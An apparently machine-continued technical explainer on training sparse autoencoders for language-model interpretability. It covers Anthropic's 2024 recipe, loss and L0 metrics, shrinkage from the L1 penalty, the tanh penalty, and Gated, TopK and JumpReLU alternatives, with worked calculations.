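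These findings are compatible because the two teams used different recipes. DeepMind still resampled dead features and constrained its decoder vectors to unit length. According to Anthropic's March notes, other changes to its setup had superseded both this one and ghost gradients. If two changes both keep features alive, the second one adopted may add little.

The other withdrawn recommendation was pruning, which in neural networks generally means removing parts that contribute little. Rajamanoharan's replication didn't cover pruning, and the April recipe doesn't include it.

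### From inspection to training loss

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number to measure whether a change had helped, and didn't find a satisfactory one. They began with a measure from information theory, by which the best dictionary minimises the total information needed to describe both the autoencoder and the data. In practice this total didn't generally correspond to how interpretable or sparse the features were. Runs with hundreds of active features per input but low reconstruction error could score better than much sparser runs.

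They ended up combining four kinds of evidence:

- They read the texts on which features activated and judged whether the features made sense.
- They plotted feature densities, looking at how many live features a run had found and how rare the rarest were.
- They measured reconstruction error.
- They tested the method on toy models, in which they knew the true features.

None of these was easy to use. Some features looked meaningless until someone studied them more closely, so a quick inspection could undercount the good ones. The team found density plots extremely useful but didn't understand everything in them. Toy models were crucial to early progress, but an autoencoder that succeeds on artificial data may still fail on a language model. For example, Google DeepMind's autoencoders in 2024 typically recovered a toy model's features perfectly without resampling or ghost gradients, which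 real models tended to require.

In April 2024 Anthropic described a much simpler procedure. It compared training losses across many values of λ, dictionary sizes and language models, on both MLP layers and the residual stream. The team was "generally excited" by changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training and left the loss about the same.

Using loss to measure progress made experiments faster and disagreements easier to settle, since anyone can compare two losses. Requiring a consistent gain also guards against changes that suit only one model. But Anthropic didn't report how much the loss varies between random seeds, so it isn't clear how often a 1% gain in a single comparison would arise by chance.

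Templeton and colleagues based their use of the loss as a proxy on experience. They found that dictionaries with a low loss at a λ of 5 tended to have interpretable features, a better L0, and fewer dead or degenerate features. They called the loss an imperfect metric and had "little confidence that it is optimal".

### Why the team distrusted L0

Anthropic warned that L0 can be unstable, although L0 and loss recovered would seem a more natural pair of measures. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

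Weak activations could produce this pattern, because L0 counts an activation of 0.005 the same as one of 5. In the April run on the one-layer model at λ = 5, about 39 features are active, with a total L1 of 11.6. If 12 of them had activations of 0.005, switching those off would lower L0 by 31% but L1 by only 0.5%. The reconstruction would move by at most 0.06, about 1% of the length of the residual.

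In related work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero could make features more specific at the weak end of their range without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. Some of the activations counted in L0 are therefore close to noise, which supports Anthropic's distrust of the metric.

The same example also shows a weakness in the loss. If a change turns off a third of the active features without making anything else worse, each input becomes much easier to read because a person has fewer features to examine. Under the 1% rule, that change might not count as an improvement. The loss is stable partly because it barely responds to weak activations.

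### What λ trades away

Anthropic published results for three values of λ on the MLP layer of a one-layer model. Each autoencoder had 131,072 features and trained for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. The last column is L1 divided by L0.

| λ | L0 | L1 | Normalized error | Loss recovered | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 3.1% | 98.3% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 6.6% | 96.4% | 0.30 |
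| 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% | 0.35 |

Raising λ from 2 to 5 removes 61 active features from an average input and lowers loss recovered by 1.9 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes only 19 more but lowers loss recovered by another 5.0 points, more than eight times as much per feature removed. The mean activation rises with λ even though a stronger penalty shrinks every activation, which suggests that the first features removed are mostly weak.

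Losses at different values of λ are not comparable, as Anthropic points out, so the loss can't be used to choose λ. The table contains enough information to show this. Multiplying the normalized error by 512, on the same assumptions as before, and adding λ times L1 gives the loss that each autoencoder would have under each coefficient:

| | Loss at λ = 2 | Loss at λ = 5 | Loss at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
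| Trained at λ = 2 | 50.1 | 101.8 | 187.9 |
| Trained at λ = 5 | 57.0 | 91.8 | 149.8 |
| Trained at λ = 10 | 81.4 | 102.8 | 138.4 |

Each autoencoder has the lowest loss under the coefficient it trained with. At λ = 5, the other two have losses 11% and 12% higher, more than ten times the improvement Anthropic looked for in a change to the recipe. These gaps don't show that either autoencoder has worse features. Anthropic says it ultimately chose the λ that gave the most useful features for its later interpretability work, so human judgement about features still entered the recipe through the choice of λ.

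Even at a fixed λ, a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the learned features better match the model's. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions that often occur together, with strengths 3 and 4. Reconstructing their sum exactly with two separate features gives an L1 of 7. A single feature pointing in the combined direction would reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Adding a third feature for the combination therefore lowers the loss, although the model has only two. If the two always occurred together, replacing both with the combination would also lower the loss.

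Anthropic acknowledged in its April notes that the work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about", and it published evaluations of interpretability in August 2024. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) write that most earlier work in the field judged progress by proxy metrics whose practical relevance was unclear. They introduced eight measures, including tests of practical uses such as making a model unlearn something. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page describes the switch of its standard ReLU autoencoders from the 2023 recipe to the April recipe as an improvement, which gives the April recipe some outside support.

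### Scaling laws

Once the team accepted the loss as its target, it could plan large runs by extrapolating from small ones. With the input dimension fixed, the compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. On a fixed compute budget, more features therefore means fewer steps, and the best split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

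Anthropic first studied this on the residual stream of a four-layer model and reported similar results when it tracked other combinations of error with L1 or L0. Templeton and colleagues then varied the number of features and training steps on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split of each compute budget between the two, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best numbers of features and steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster.

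The published plots omit some units because Sonnet is proprietary, so the exponents in this example are invented. If the best number of features grew as compute to the power 0.55 and the best number of training steps as compute to the power 0.45, ten times the compute would call for about 3.5 times as many features and 2.8 times as many steps. The number of steps also determines the amount of data, since training uses each activation only once.

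The team held the learning rate fixed while sweeping over the number of features and training steps, then tried different rates at the best settings for several compute budgets. The best rate fell approximately as a power law as the budget grew, and the team extrapolated that trend to its larger runs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also extrapolated learning rates from small runs, although by default they used neither warm-up nor decay.

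Tuning the learning rate after the number of features and training steps leaves some doubt about the trends. If larger budgets need lower learning rates, a fixed rate suits some budgets in the sweep better than others, which could skew the fitted curves. Anthropic warned in April that optimizing the learning rate jointly with features and steps might change the results. Any flaw in the loss also affects the scaling laws, because the "best" split of a budget between features and steps is the one that minimizes the loss.

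### The recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the recipe to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also hoped this choice would reduce cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads a feature over several layers. They expected the middle of the model to have the most interesting abstract features.

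The three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, all used a λ of 5, the default from the April notes. The team tried a narrow range of learning rates suggested by the scaling laws and kept the one with the lowest loss. They also used the scaling laws to set the number of training steps for the largest autoencoder.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. These bounds hold for all three autoencoders, so they don't show how much the larger dictionaries improved on the smallest.

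A λ that Anthropic had used on small models thus gave sparse results on a production model without retuning. Fewer than 300 active features is under 0.03% of the smallest dictionary and under 0.001% of the largest, but it was still a high count by the standards of the time. *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) compares it with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. According to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Anthropic's 2023 paper had recommended an L0 of only 10 to 20, but the DeepMind researchers thought higher values were reasonable for models more complex than a one-layer transformer. Joseph Bloom, replying to Burget, suggested that the true number of active features might be very high, or that many of the counted features might be too weak to matter, and cautioned against targeting any particular L0.

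The result for fidelity is weaker. If 35% of the variance is missing, the error is typically about 59% as long as the activation's deviation from its mean, since $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$. In April, an autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained at the same λ on the residual stream of a four-layer model, had a normalized error of 16% with 33 active features. The autoencoders on Sonnet may have left out about twice as large a share while using up to nine times as many active features, though the two measures of error may use slightly different baselines. A larger model presumably represents more on each token, which could explain the difference, but so could limits of the recipe, such as too few features or too little training. The published results don't separate these explanations.

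Larger autoencoders reached lower losses, as the scaling laws predicted. The team chose the length of the 34-million-feature run to minimise the loss, but about 65% of the features were dead. Either the extrapolation missed the best split of compute between features and training steps at that size, or the split with the lowest loss leaves most of the dictionary unused. The loss has no term for dead features, so they affect it only by failing to improve reconstruction.

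Burget described the work as mostly existing techniques applied to a larger model, with few innovations. That is a fair description of the training method, and it makes the run a useful test of the April recipe. Templeton and colleagues didn't treat the lower losses as proof that the features were good. For each of four features, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating examples matched the team's description. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less well, but the team had picked those features because they were easy to interpret.

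## Shrinkage and the tanh penalty tried in early 2024

An L1 penalty causes shrinkage, also called feature suppression, even in an autoencoder that has learned exactly the right directions. In February 2024 Anthropic described an attempt to remove it with a different penalty, based on the tanh function. The tanh penalty gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy, but the features were harder to interpret. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders that Anthropic published in May were trained with L1.

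### Shrinkage in a single feature

Suppose that one feature is present with true strength $a$, that its decoder vector has length one and points in the right direction, and that nothing else is active. If the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of $g$, the loss is

$$(a - g)^2 + \lambda g .$$

The slope with respect to $g$ is $-2(a - g) + \lambda$, which is zero at $g = a - \lambda/2$. Since an activation can't be negative, the best value is

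$$g = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With λ at 5, a feature with a strength of 10 gets an activation of 7.5. The correct activation of 10 would have no error but a penalty of 50. At 7.5, the squared error is 6.25 and the penalty is 37.5, for a lower total loss of 43.75. A feature with a strength of 2 gets an activation of zero, because any activation would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error.

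Shrinkage subtracts the same amount from every activation above the threshold, so weak features lose the largest share. At a strength of 20 a feature keeps 88% of its activation, at 5 it keeps half, and at 3 only a sixth. The order of a feature's activations doesn't change, so it is still most active on the same texts. The damage appears when researchers put the reconstruction back into the language model.

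The norm-weighted penalty of April 2024 doesn't help, because the best length for the feature's contribution is again $a - \lambda/2$.

### Several features at once

The formula changes when active features overlap. Suppose $k$ features are active and every two of their directions have a cosine similarity of $c$. As long as no activation reaches zero, each one falls short by

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{1 + (k-1)c} .$$

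If the directions are perpendicular, $c$ is zero and each feature loses the full λ/2, or 2.5. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, each loses only 1.67, because each also supplies part of what the other is missing.

Overlap probably matters a lot in practice. In Anthropic's April run on a one-layer model with λ at 5, about 39 features were active on an average input. If their directions had been perpendicular, shrinkage alone would have left an error of length about $2.5\sqrt{39}$, or 15.6. The actual length was about 5.8, assuming 512 neurons. Either the features active together had overlapping directions, or the encoder was not computing the activations with the lowest loss. In both cases, λ/2 is a poor estimate of how much is missing from each activation in a real autoencoder.

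### What one λ means in models of different sizes

The threshold λ/2 doesn't grow with the dimension, so Anthropic's input scaling doesn't guarantee that a given λ has the same effect in every model. At the default λ of 5, the threshold is 11% of the average input length in 512 dimensions but only 4% in 4,096. The formula for a single feature also gives the difference in shrinkage, although this result is derived from the loss and Anthropic didn't report it.

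If an input of length $\sqrt{n}$ consists of $k$ perpendicular features of equal strength, each has a strength of $\sqrt{n/k}$ and loses the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} .$$

With ten active features, shrinkage is 35% in 512 dimensions but 12% in 4,096. The larger model would need 80 active features per input to reach 35%. If the number stays at ten, λ has to grow with $\sqrt{n}$ to keep the shrinkage equal, from 5 to about 14 in this example.

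Nobody knows how the number of features in a language model's activations grows with the activations' dimension, so Anthropic's scaling could still be about right. If the number of features grows more slowly than the dimension, a λ of 5 is a lighter penalty in a large model, which would mean less shrinkage and more weak features. Sonnet's autoencoders had up to 300 features active per token, which is weak evidence for this. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's dimension.

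### How much real autoencoders shrink

The simplest test for shrinkage compares the length of the reconstruction with the length of the input. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the sixth.

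This ratio exaggerates shrinkage, because an imperfect autoencoder should produce reconstructions shorter than its inputs even without an L1 penalty. If it misses a tenth of the input's squared length and has no other bias, the ratio of lengths is about $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 95%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* corrects for this with a measure called relative reconstruction bias:

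$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]} .$$

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that a single scaling factor can achieve. An unbiased autoencoder has a γ of 1, and shrinkage lowers it. In the Google DeepMind team's tests on a one-layer model and Pythia 2.8B, ordinary L1 autoencoders had a γ below 1, and γ fell further as λ rose.

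Anthropic's April results don't include γ, but they contain enough to estimate it. At the end of training, making all the decoder vectors slightly longer or shorter should no longer lower the loss. If the decoder bias has also settled, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(x - \hat{x}) \cdot \hat{x}] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{L1}] .$$

For the one-layer run at λ = 5, the right-hand side is $2.5 \times 11.6 = 29$. The input has a squared length of 512 and the squared error is 34, so the reconstruction has a squared length of $512 - 2 \times 29 - 34 = 420$, and γ is $420/449$, or 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.96 at λ = 2 and 0.91 at λ = 10, so the reconstructions are about 4%, 6% and 9% too small at λ = 2, 5 and 10. Correcting the λ = 5 run with a single scaling factor would lower its squared error by only about 6%, so uniform shrinkage explains little of that error.

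Shrinkage can also vary by feature and by input, which a single factor doesn't capture. To test for this, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the features the encoder had activated and, with the decoder fixed, searched for the activations that gave the lowest squared error. On average, the search raised the activations of standard ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them down. It did not do so for TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty.

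*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats this test and reports that the search raised an L1 autoencoder's activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. Part of the improvement in reconstruction may come from correcting interference between features, since the search fits every input separately. The rise in average activation is better evidence of shrinkage, because interference alone would not obviously make activations too low on average.

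### A penalty that levels off

In February 2024 Anthropic wrote that shrinkage was probably at least part of the reason its autoencoders recovered less of the MLP loss than it had hoped. It tried replacing each feature's L1 cost with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx),$$

where $x$ is the activation and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The slope of this penalty is $A\,(1 - \tanh^2(Bx))$. It equals $A$ at zero, just as the slope of an L1 penalty equals λ, and it falls towards zero as the activation grows. A feature on the edge of activating gets the same push towards zero as under L1, and a strongly active feature gets almost none.

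The table compares the two penalties, with λ and $A$ both at 5 and $B$ at 1. These values are only an illustration.

| Activation | L1 penalty | L1 slope | Tanh penalty | Tanh slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.81 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 4.98 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 5.00 | below 0.0001 |

A lone feature with a strength of 3 would have an activation of 2.97 under this tanh penalty, compared with 0.5 under L1. At a strength of 10, the tanh penalty causes negligible shrinkage.

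Because the penalty levels off at $A/B$, it roughly counts the active features, which makes it closer to L0 than L1 is. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, which Anthropic cites for the idea, Hurley and Rickard (2008) give this as the reason people use tanh. They also point out that tanh treats one large value as sparser than two smaller ones with the same sum. With the constants above, the tanh penalty is 5.0 for a single activation of 4 and 9.6 for two activations of 2, while the L1 penalty is 20 in both cases. Of the fifteen measures they compared, including tanh, only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met all six of their criteria.

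Anthropic's autoencoders with the tanh penalty recovered more of the language model's loss at the same L0, "often by a wide margin", so they did better on the measures that most researchers were using. But their features were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to features that were active very often. The tanh penalty produced many more of these than L1 did, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens.

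L0 can't reveal this problem, because it is the sum of the features' densities. A hundred features each active on 10% of tokens add 10 to L0, and so do 10,000 features each active on 0.1%. The second group is much more likely to contain features that respond to one specific thing.

### Why the simplest explanation failed

Anthropic had no solid theory of why tanh produced such features. One idea was that the L1 penalty helps by pushing down strong activations. If a feature has an activation of 10 on a fifth of all tokens, the penalty on each of those tokens is 10 under L1 but only about 1 under tanh. Tanh therefore penalizes a feature that is both strong and frequent much less than L1 does.

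The simplest version of this idea is that frequent features survive under tanh because the total push towards lower activations that they receive during training is too small. If so, a large enough increase in the penalty should eliminate them. Anthropic raised the penalty and the frequent features did not disappear, so it rejected this version.

That test doesn't rule out a variant of the idea. Raising $A$ multiplies the slope everywhere, but at an activation of 10 the slope is so close to zero that even a hundredfold increase leaves it below 0.0001. If the frequent features were strongly active most of the time, no realistic increase in $A$ would have pushed their activations down. Lowering $B$ would have, because it raises the slope at large activations. But as $B$ approaches zero, the penalty approaches $Ax$, which is the L1 penalty and causes the same shrinkage. Anthropic varied both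 constants over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture, but none of this solved the problem.

Some of the frequent features may also have been real. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a later workshop paper, examines features active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of them have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active at the same time. A ReLU autoencoder would need such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. These features also span much the same space from one random seed to the next, although the individual features differ. These findings concern other autoencoders, and they don't make the features easier to interpret.

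Anthropic put tanh aside "for now". It still thought that high loss recovery would probably require a solution to shrinkage, perhaps another modified penalty, but tanh no longer looked promising. That judgement applied to the training setup of February 2024, which Anthropic had changed by March. When Anthropic tested tanh again in August, the problem had gone.

### Fine-tuning without the penalty

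Another remedy is to train with L1 and correct the activations afterwards. Statisticians make a similar correction with the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. They use the Lasso to choose which variables to include, then refit the model with only those variables and no penalty.

Wright and Sharkey applied the idea to their Pythia-70M autoencoders. Because they divide the squared error by the dimension $d$, their formula for shrinkage subtracts $cd/2$ instead of λ/2, where $c$ is their L1 coefficient. With $c = 0.002$ and $d = 512$, a lone feature loses 0.51, and one with a strength below 0.51 disappears.

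They gave each feature a scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder, then trained selected parts of the autoencoder on reconstruction error alone. The encoder had to be frozen because it determines which features are active, and every version that trained any part of it made the autoencoder far less sparse. With the encoder frozen, L0 stayed exactly the same. The fine-tuning used the same 100 million tokens as the original training, but these versions converged after 20 to 30 million.

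The table gives averages over the six layers. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the perplexity gap is the increase caused by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

| What they trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder, with the L1 penalty | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
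| Scaling factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors and the whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The gains were modest. At the first layer, training the whole decoder lowered perplexity from 94 to 79, compared with about 38 for the unmodified language model. The decoder vectors barely changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new.

Some of the improvement probably came from changes other than correcting shrinkage. The sixth layer's reconstructions were already almost as long as its inputs, yet fine-tuning lowered its squared error by 12%, the largest reduction of any layer. Training the decoder on reconstruction error can improve its directions and bias as well as its scale.

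The results also don't fully match the formula, which predicts that every feature loses the same amount, however often it is active. Wright and Sharkey found that the amount fine-tuning added back had little relation to a feature's average strength, as predicted. But features that were active more often gained more (a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of frequency). They suggest that interference adds noise to rare features in the encoder, which also lowers their activations, and that fine-tuning the decoder can't repair this.

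*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* used learned scaling factors to correct shrinkage, and a reader asked why it didn't simply add $cd/2$ back to each active feature. That would exactly correct a feature that is active alone, but it would add too much when features overlap, and it would turn every tiny accidental activation into a sizeable one. Scaling avoids that problem but can't exactly undo a subtraction. With λ at 5, strengths of 5 and 10 become activations of 2.5 and 7.5, which need different factors, 2 and 1.33, to restore them. Neither method can bring back a feature that the penalty has reduced to zero.

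*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* contains a stricter test on a one-layer model. The Google DeepMind team froze an ordinary L1 autoencoder and learned a scaling factor and a shift for each feature. This eliminated the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the L1 autoencoder and the team's Gated design. The rest must come from the encoder and decoder directions, which the L1 penalty also influences during training and which can't be repaired by correcting the activations. If that holds more widely, shrinkage is the most visible effect of the L1 penalty, but the penalty's influence on the directions does more harm.

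Other researchers did adopt the method. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes removing some features from trained autoencoders, then fine-tuning the decoder and scaling factors with the encoder frozen. The fine-tuning was also meant to repair damage from the removal.

### Anthropic's view of the damage

Anthropic said in its February note on the tanh experiment that it would be "quite excited" to see more work like Wright and Sharkey's. It did not adopt their method, and its April recipe includes no fine-tuning after training. However, Anthropic thought that something like the method might plausibly help, and it listed shrinkage among the areas for improvement.

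In the limitations section of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, published in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues write that the L1 penalty is well known to cause shrinkage and that they believe this "significantly harms sparse autoencoder performance". They expected the harm to persist no matter how much compute they used, even if the autoencoder had learned every feature. The derivation for a single feature supports this, because it assumes a perfect decoder direction and still gives an error of λ/2.

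The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations unexplained, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" does not estimate how much of this was due to shrinkage. It mentions Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning and DeepMind's Gated autoencoders as possible solutions, and describes Anthropic's own work on a tanh penalty as unsuccessful. According to the paper, the penalty improved the proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable "for unknown reasons".

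## Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and how they compare with L1

Between April and July 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three designs that stop the sparsity penalty from shrinking active features. Google DeepMind's Gated autoencoder keeps an L1 penalty but uses it only to decide which features are active. OpenAI's TopK has no sparsity penalty, and Google DeepMind's JumpReLU penalizes L0 instead of L1. Gated and TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 autoencoders at the same L0, and JumpReLU matched or beat the other two. But most of the L1 autoencoders in these tests followed Anthropic's 2023 recipe. Later work also found that L1 gives more consistent features across random seeds.

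### What each activation function keeps

A ReLU encoder uses the same cutoff to decide whether a feature is active and to measure how strong it is. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses a toy feature, present on half of inputs, to show why this is a problem. When the feature is present, its pre-activation (the encoder's value before the activation function) averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features gives a pre-activation that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

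With a cutoff at 0, ReLU measures the feature's strength correctly but is active on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Lowering the bias by 1 reduces these false activations to 16% of such inputs, but a typical activation of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output restores the average, but then 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. Whatever penalty it trains with, a ReLU encoder can avoid false activations only by distorting the true ones.

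TopK and JumpReLU avoid this tradeoff by leaving the activations they keep unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$, which it learns during training:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table applies all three functions to the same six pre-activations, with $k = 2$ for TopK.

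| Feature | Pre-activation | JumpReLU threshold | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU leaves five features active. Lowering every bias enough to silence features 3 to 5, a reduction of 1.2, would also cut feature 1 from 5.0 to 3.8. TopK keeps features 1 and 2, while JumpReLU keeps features 1 and 3 because feature 2 has a high threshold and feature 3 a low one. If every feature except feature 1 were at 0.3 or below, JumpReLU would keep only feature 1, while TopK would still keep two features.

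*AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from sparsity penalties. Suppose that, for a pre-activation $z$, the activation $f \ge 0$ minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - f)^2$ plus a penalty. The L1 penalty $\lambda f$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \lambda)$. A fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for any activation above zero gives JumpReLU, which outputs $z$ if it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and zero otherwise. A limit on the number of active features gives TopK. *AbsTopK* treats the plain ReLU as the L1 case with $\lambda$ close to zero, and says this is why it does worse. That explanation is incomplete, because a trained encoder's bias can supply the missing $-\lambda$. The ReLU autoencoder can then be just as sparse, but its activations shrink.

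### Gated autoencoders still use L1

The Gated autoencoder computes two pre-activations for each feature:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi_{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}} .$$

A feature is active only if its gate value is above zero, and its activation is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}})$. Two separate encoders would add 50% more parameters, so the Google DeepMind team made each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ a positive multiple of the same row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. This leaves only two extra numbers per feature, the multiple and the second bias. With the rows tied this way, the Gated encoder computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder, and the two designs differ only in their training.

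The gate's on-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, for the same reason that L0 has none. The team therefore trained on three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate},i}) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}} \rVert^2 .$$

The first term of the Gated autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error of its output. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate values. The third is the reconstruction error from using the positive gate values as activations, with a copy of the decoder that this term doesn't update. The second and third terms together are the ordinary L1 loss with a fixed decoder, so a Gated autoencoder contains an L1 autoencoder that selects the features.

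With λ at 5, a lone feature of strength 10 gets a gate value of 7.5, the same shrunken value that an L1 autoencoder would give it. The shrinkage does no harm in the gate, which only has to be above zero. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can return the full 10. A feature of strength 2 still disappears, because the gate has the same cutoff as the L1 autoencoder, λ/2, which is 2.5 here.

Tests on a one-layer model support confining the L1 penalty to the gate. Letting the third loss term train the decoder worsened the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. Using two separate encoders made the tradeoff slightly worse, despite the extra parameters.

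When Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried Anthropic's norm-weighted penalty in this design, they also let the third term train the decoder, and the tradeoff stayed about the same. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone. If training the decoder on the third term reduces accuracy on Gemma 2 9B as it did on the one-layer model, the norm-weighted penalty may have brought a small gain that made up for it.

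### TopK and OpenAI's auxiliary loss

TopK replaces the ReLU in the 2023 encoder and drops the penalty from the loss:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

TopK autoencoders come from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. They have no penalty pushing activations towards zero, and researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for the right λ, as they must with L1. L0 can be very sensitive to λ. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised L0 from about 7 to 151 in autoencoders for a vision model, so neither L1 run had an L0 close to those of the TopK runs, which were 16 and 32.

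Gao and colleagues suspect that using exactly $k$ features on every token is wasteful, since some tokens presumably need fewer than others. TopK training also fits the autoencoder to the chosen $k$. When they let a trained autoencoder use more features than it had trained with, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Training on the sum of two losses, one with $k$ features and one with $4k$ at an eighth of the weight, corrected this but slightly raised the error at $k$.

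Features can still die under TopK, because one that never ranks among the $k$ largest gets no gradient from the main loss. OpenAI's auxiliary loss, called AuxK, gives these features something to learn from:

1. Mark a feature as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the input that the autoencoder missed.
3. Reconstruct the residual from the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and call the result $\hat{e}$.
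4. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the loss.

AuxK resembles Anthropic's ghost gradients but doesn't use an exponential or fix the output at half the length of the residual. A lone dead feature therefore doesn't get the oversized update that Rajamanoharan found with ghost gradients. AuxK also takes less compute than ghost gradients, since it reuses the encoder's computation and adds only about 10% to the compute used in training.

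OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of its features were dead, which left about 15 million live. By the same definition, Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features, from a dictionary twice the size. In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million features, Gao and colleagues found that most of the reduction in dead features came from combining an auxiliary loss, AuxK, with an encoder that starts parallel to the decoder. Anthropic's April recipe also starts the encoder parallel to the decoder but has no auxiliary loss, which may explain part of the difference. The language models and sparsity methods also differed.

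### JumpReLU and a penalty on L0

JumpReLU autoencoders train on the quantity that L1 stands in for:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. For any single input, a tiny change in a threshold almost never switches a feature on or off, so the loss is flat. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss does have a slope, because moving the threshold changes the share of inputs on which the feature is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that

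$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the pre-activation $z_i$ falls close to the threshold. The bracket compares how much the feature reduces reconstruction error on those borderline inputs with λ, the penalty for keeping it active. If the reduction is less than λ, gradient descent raises the feature's threshold.

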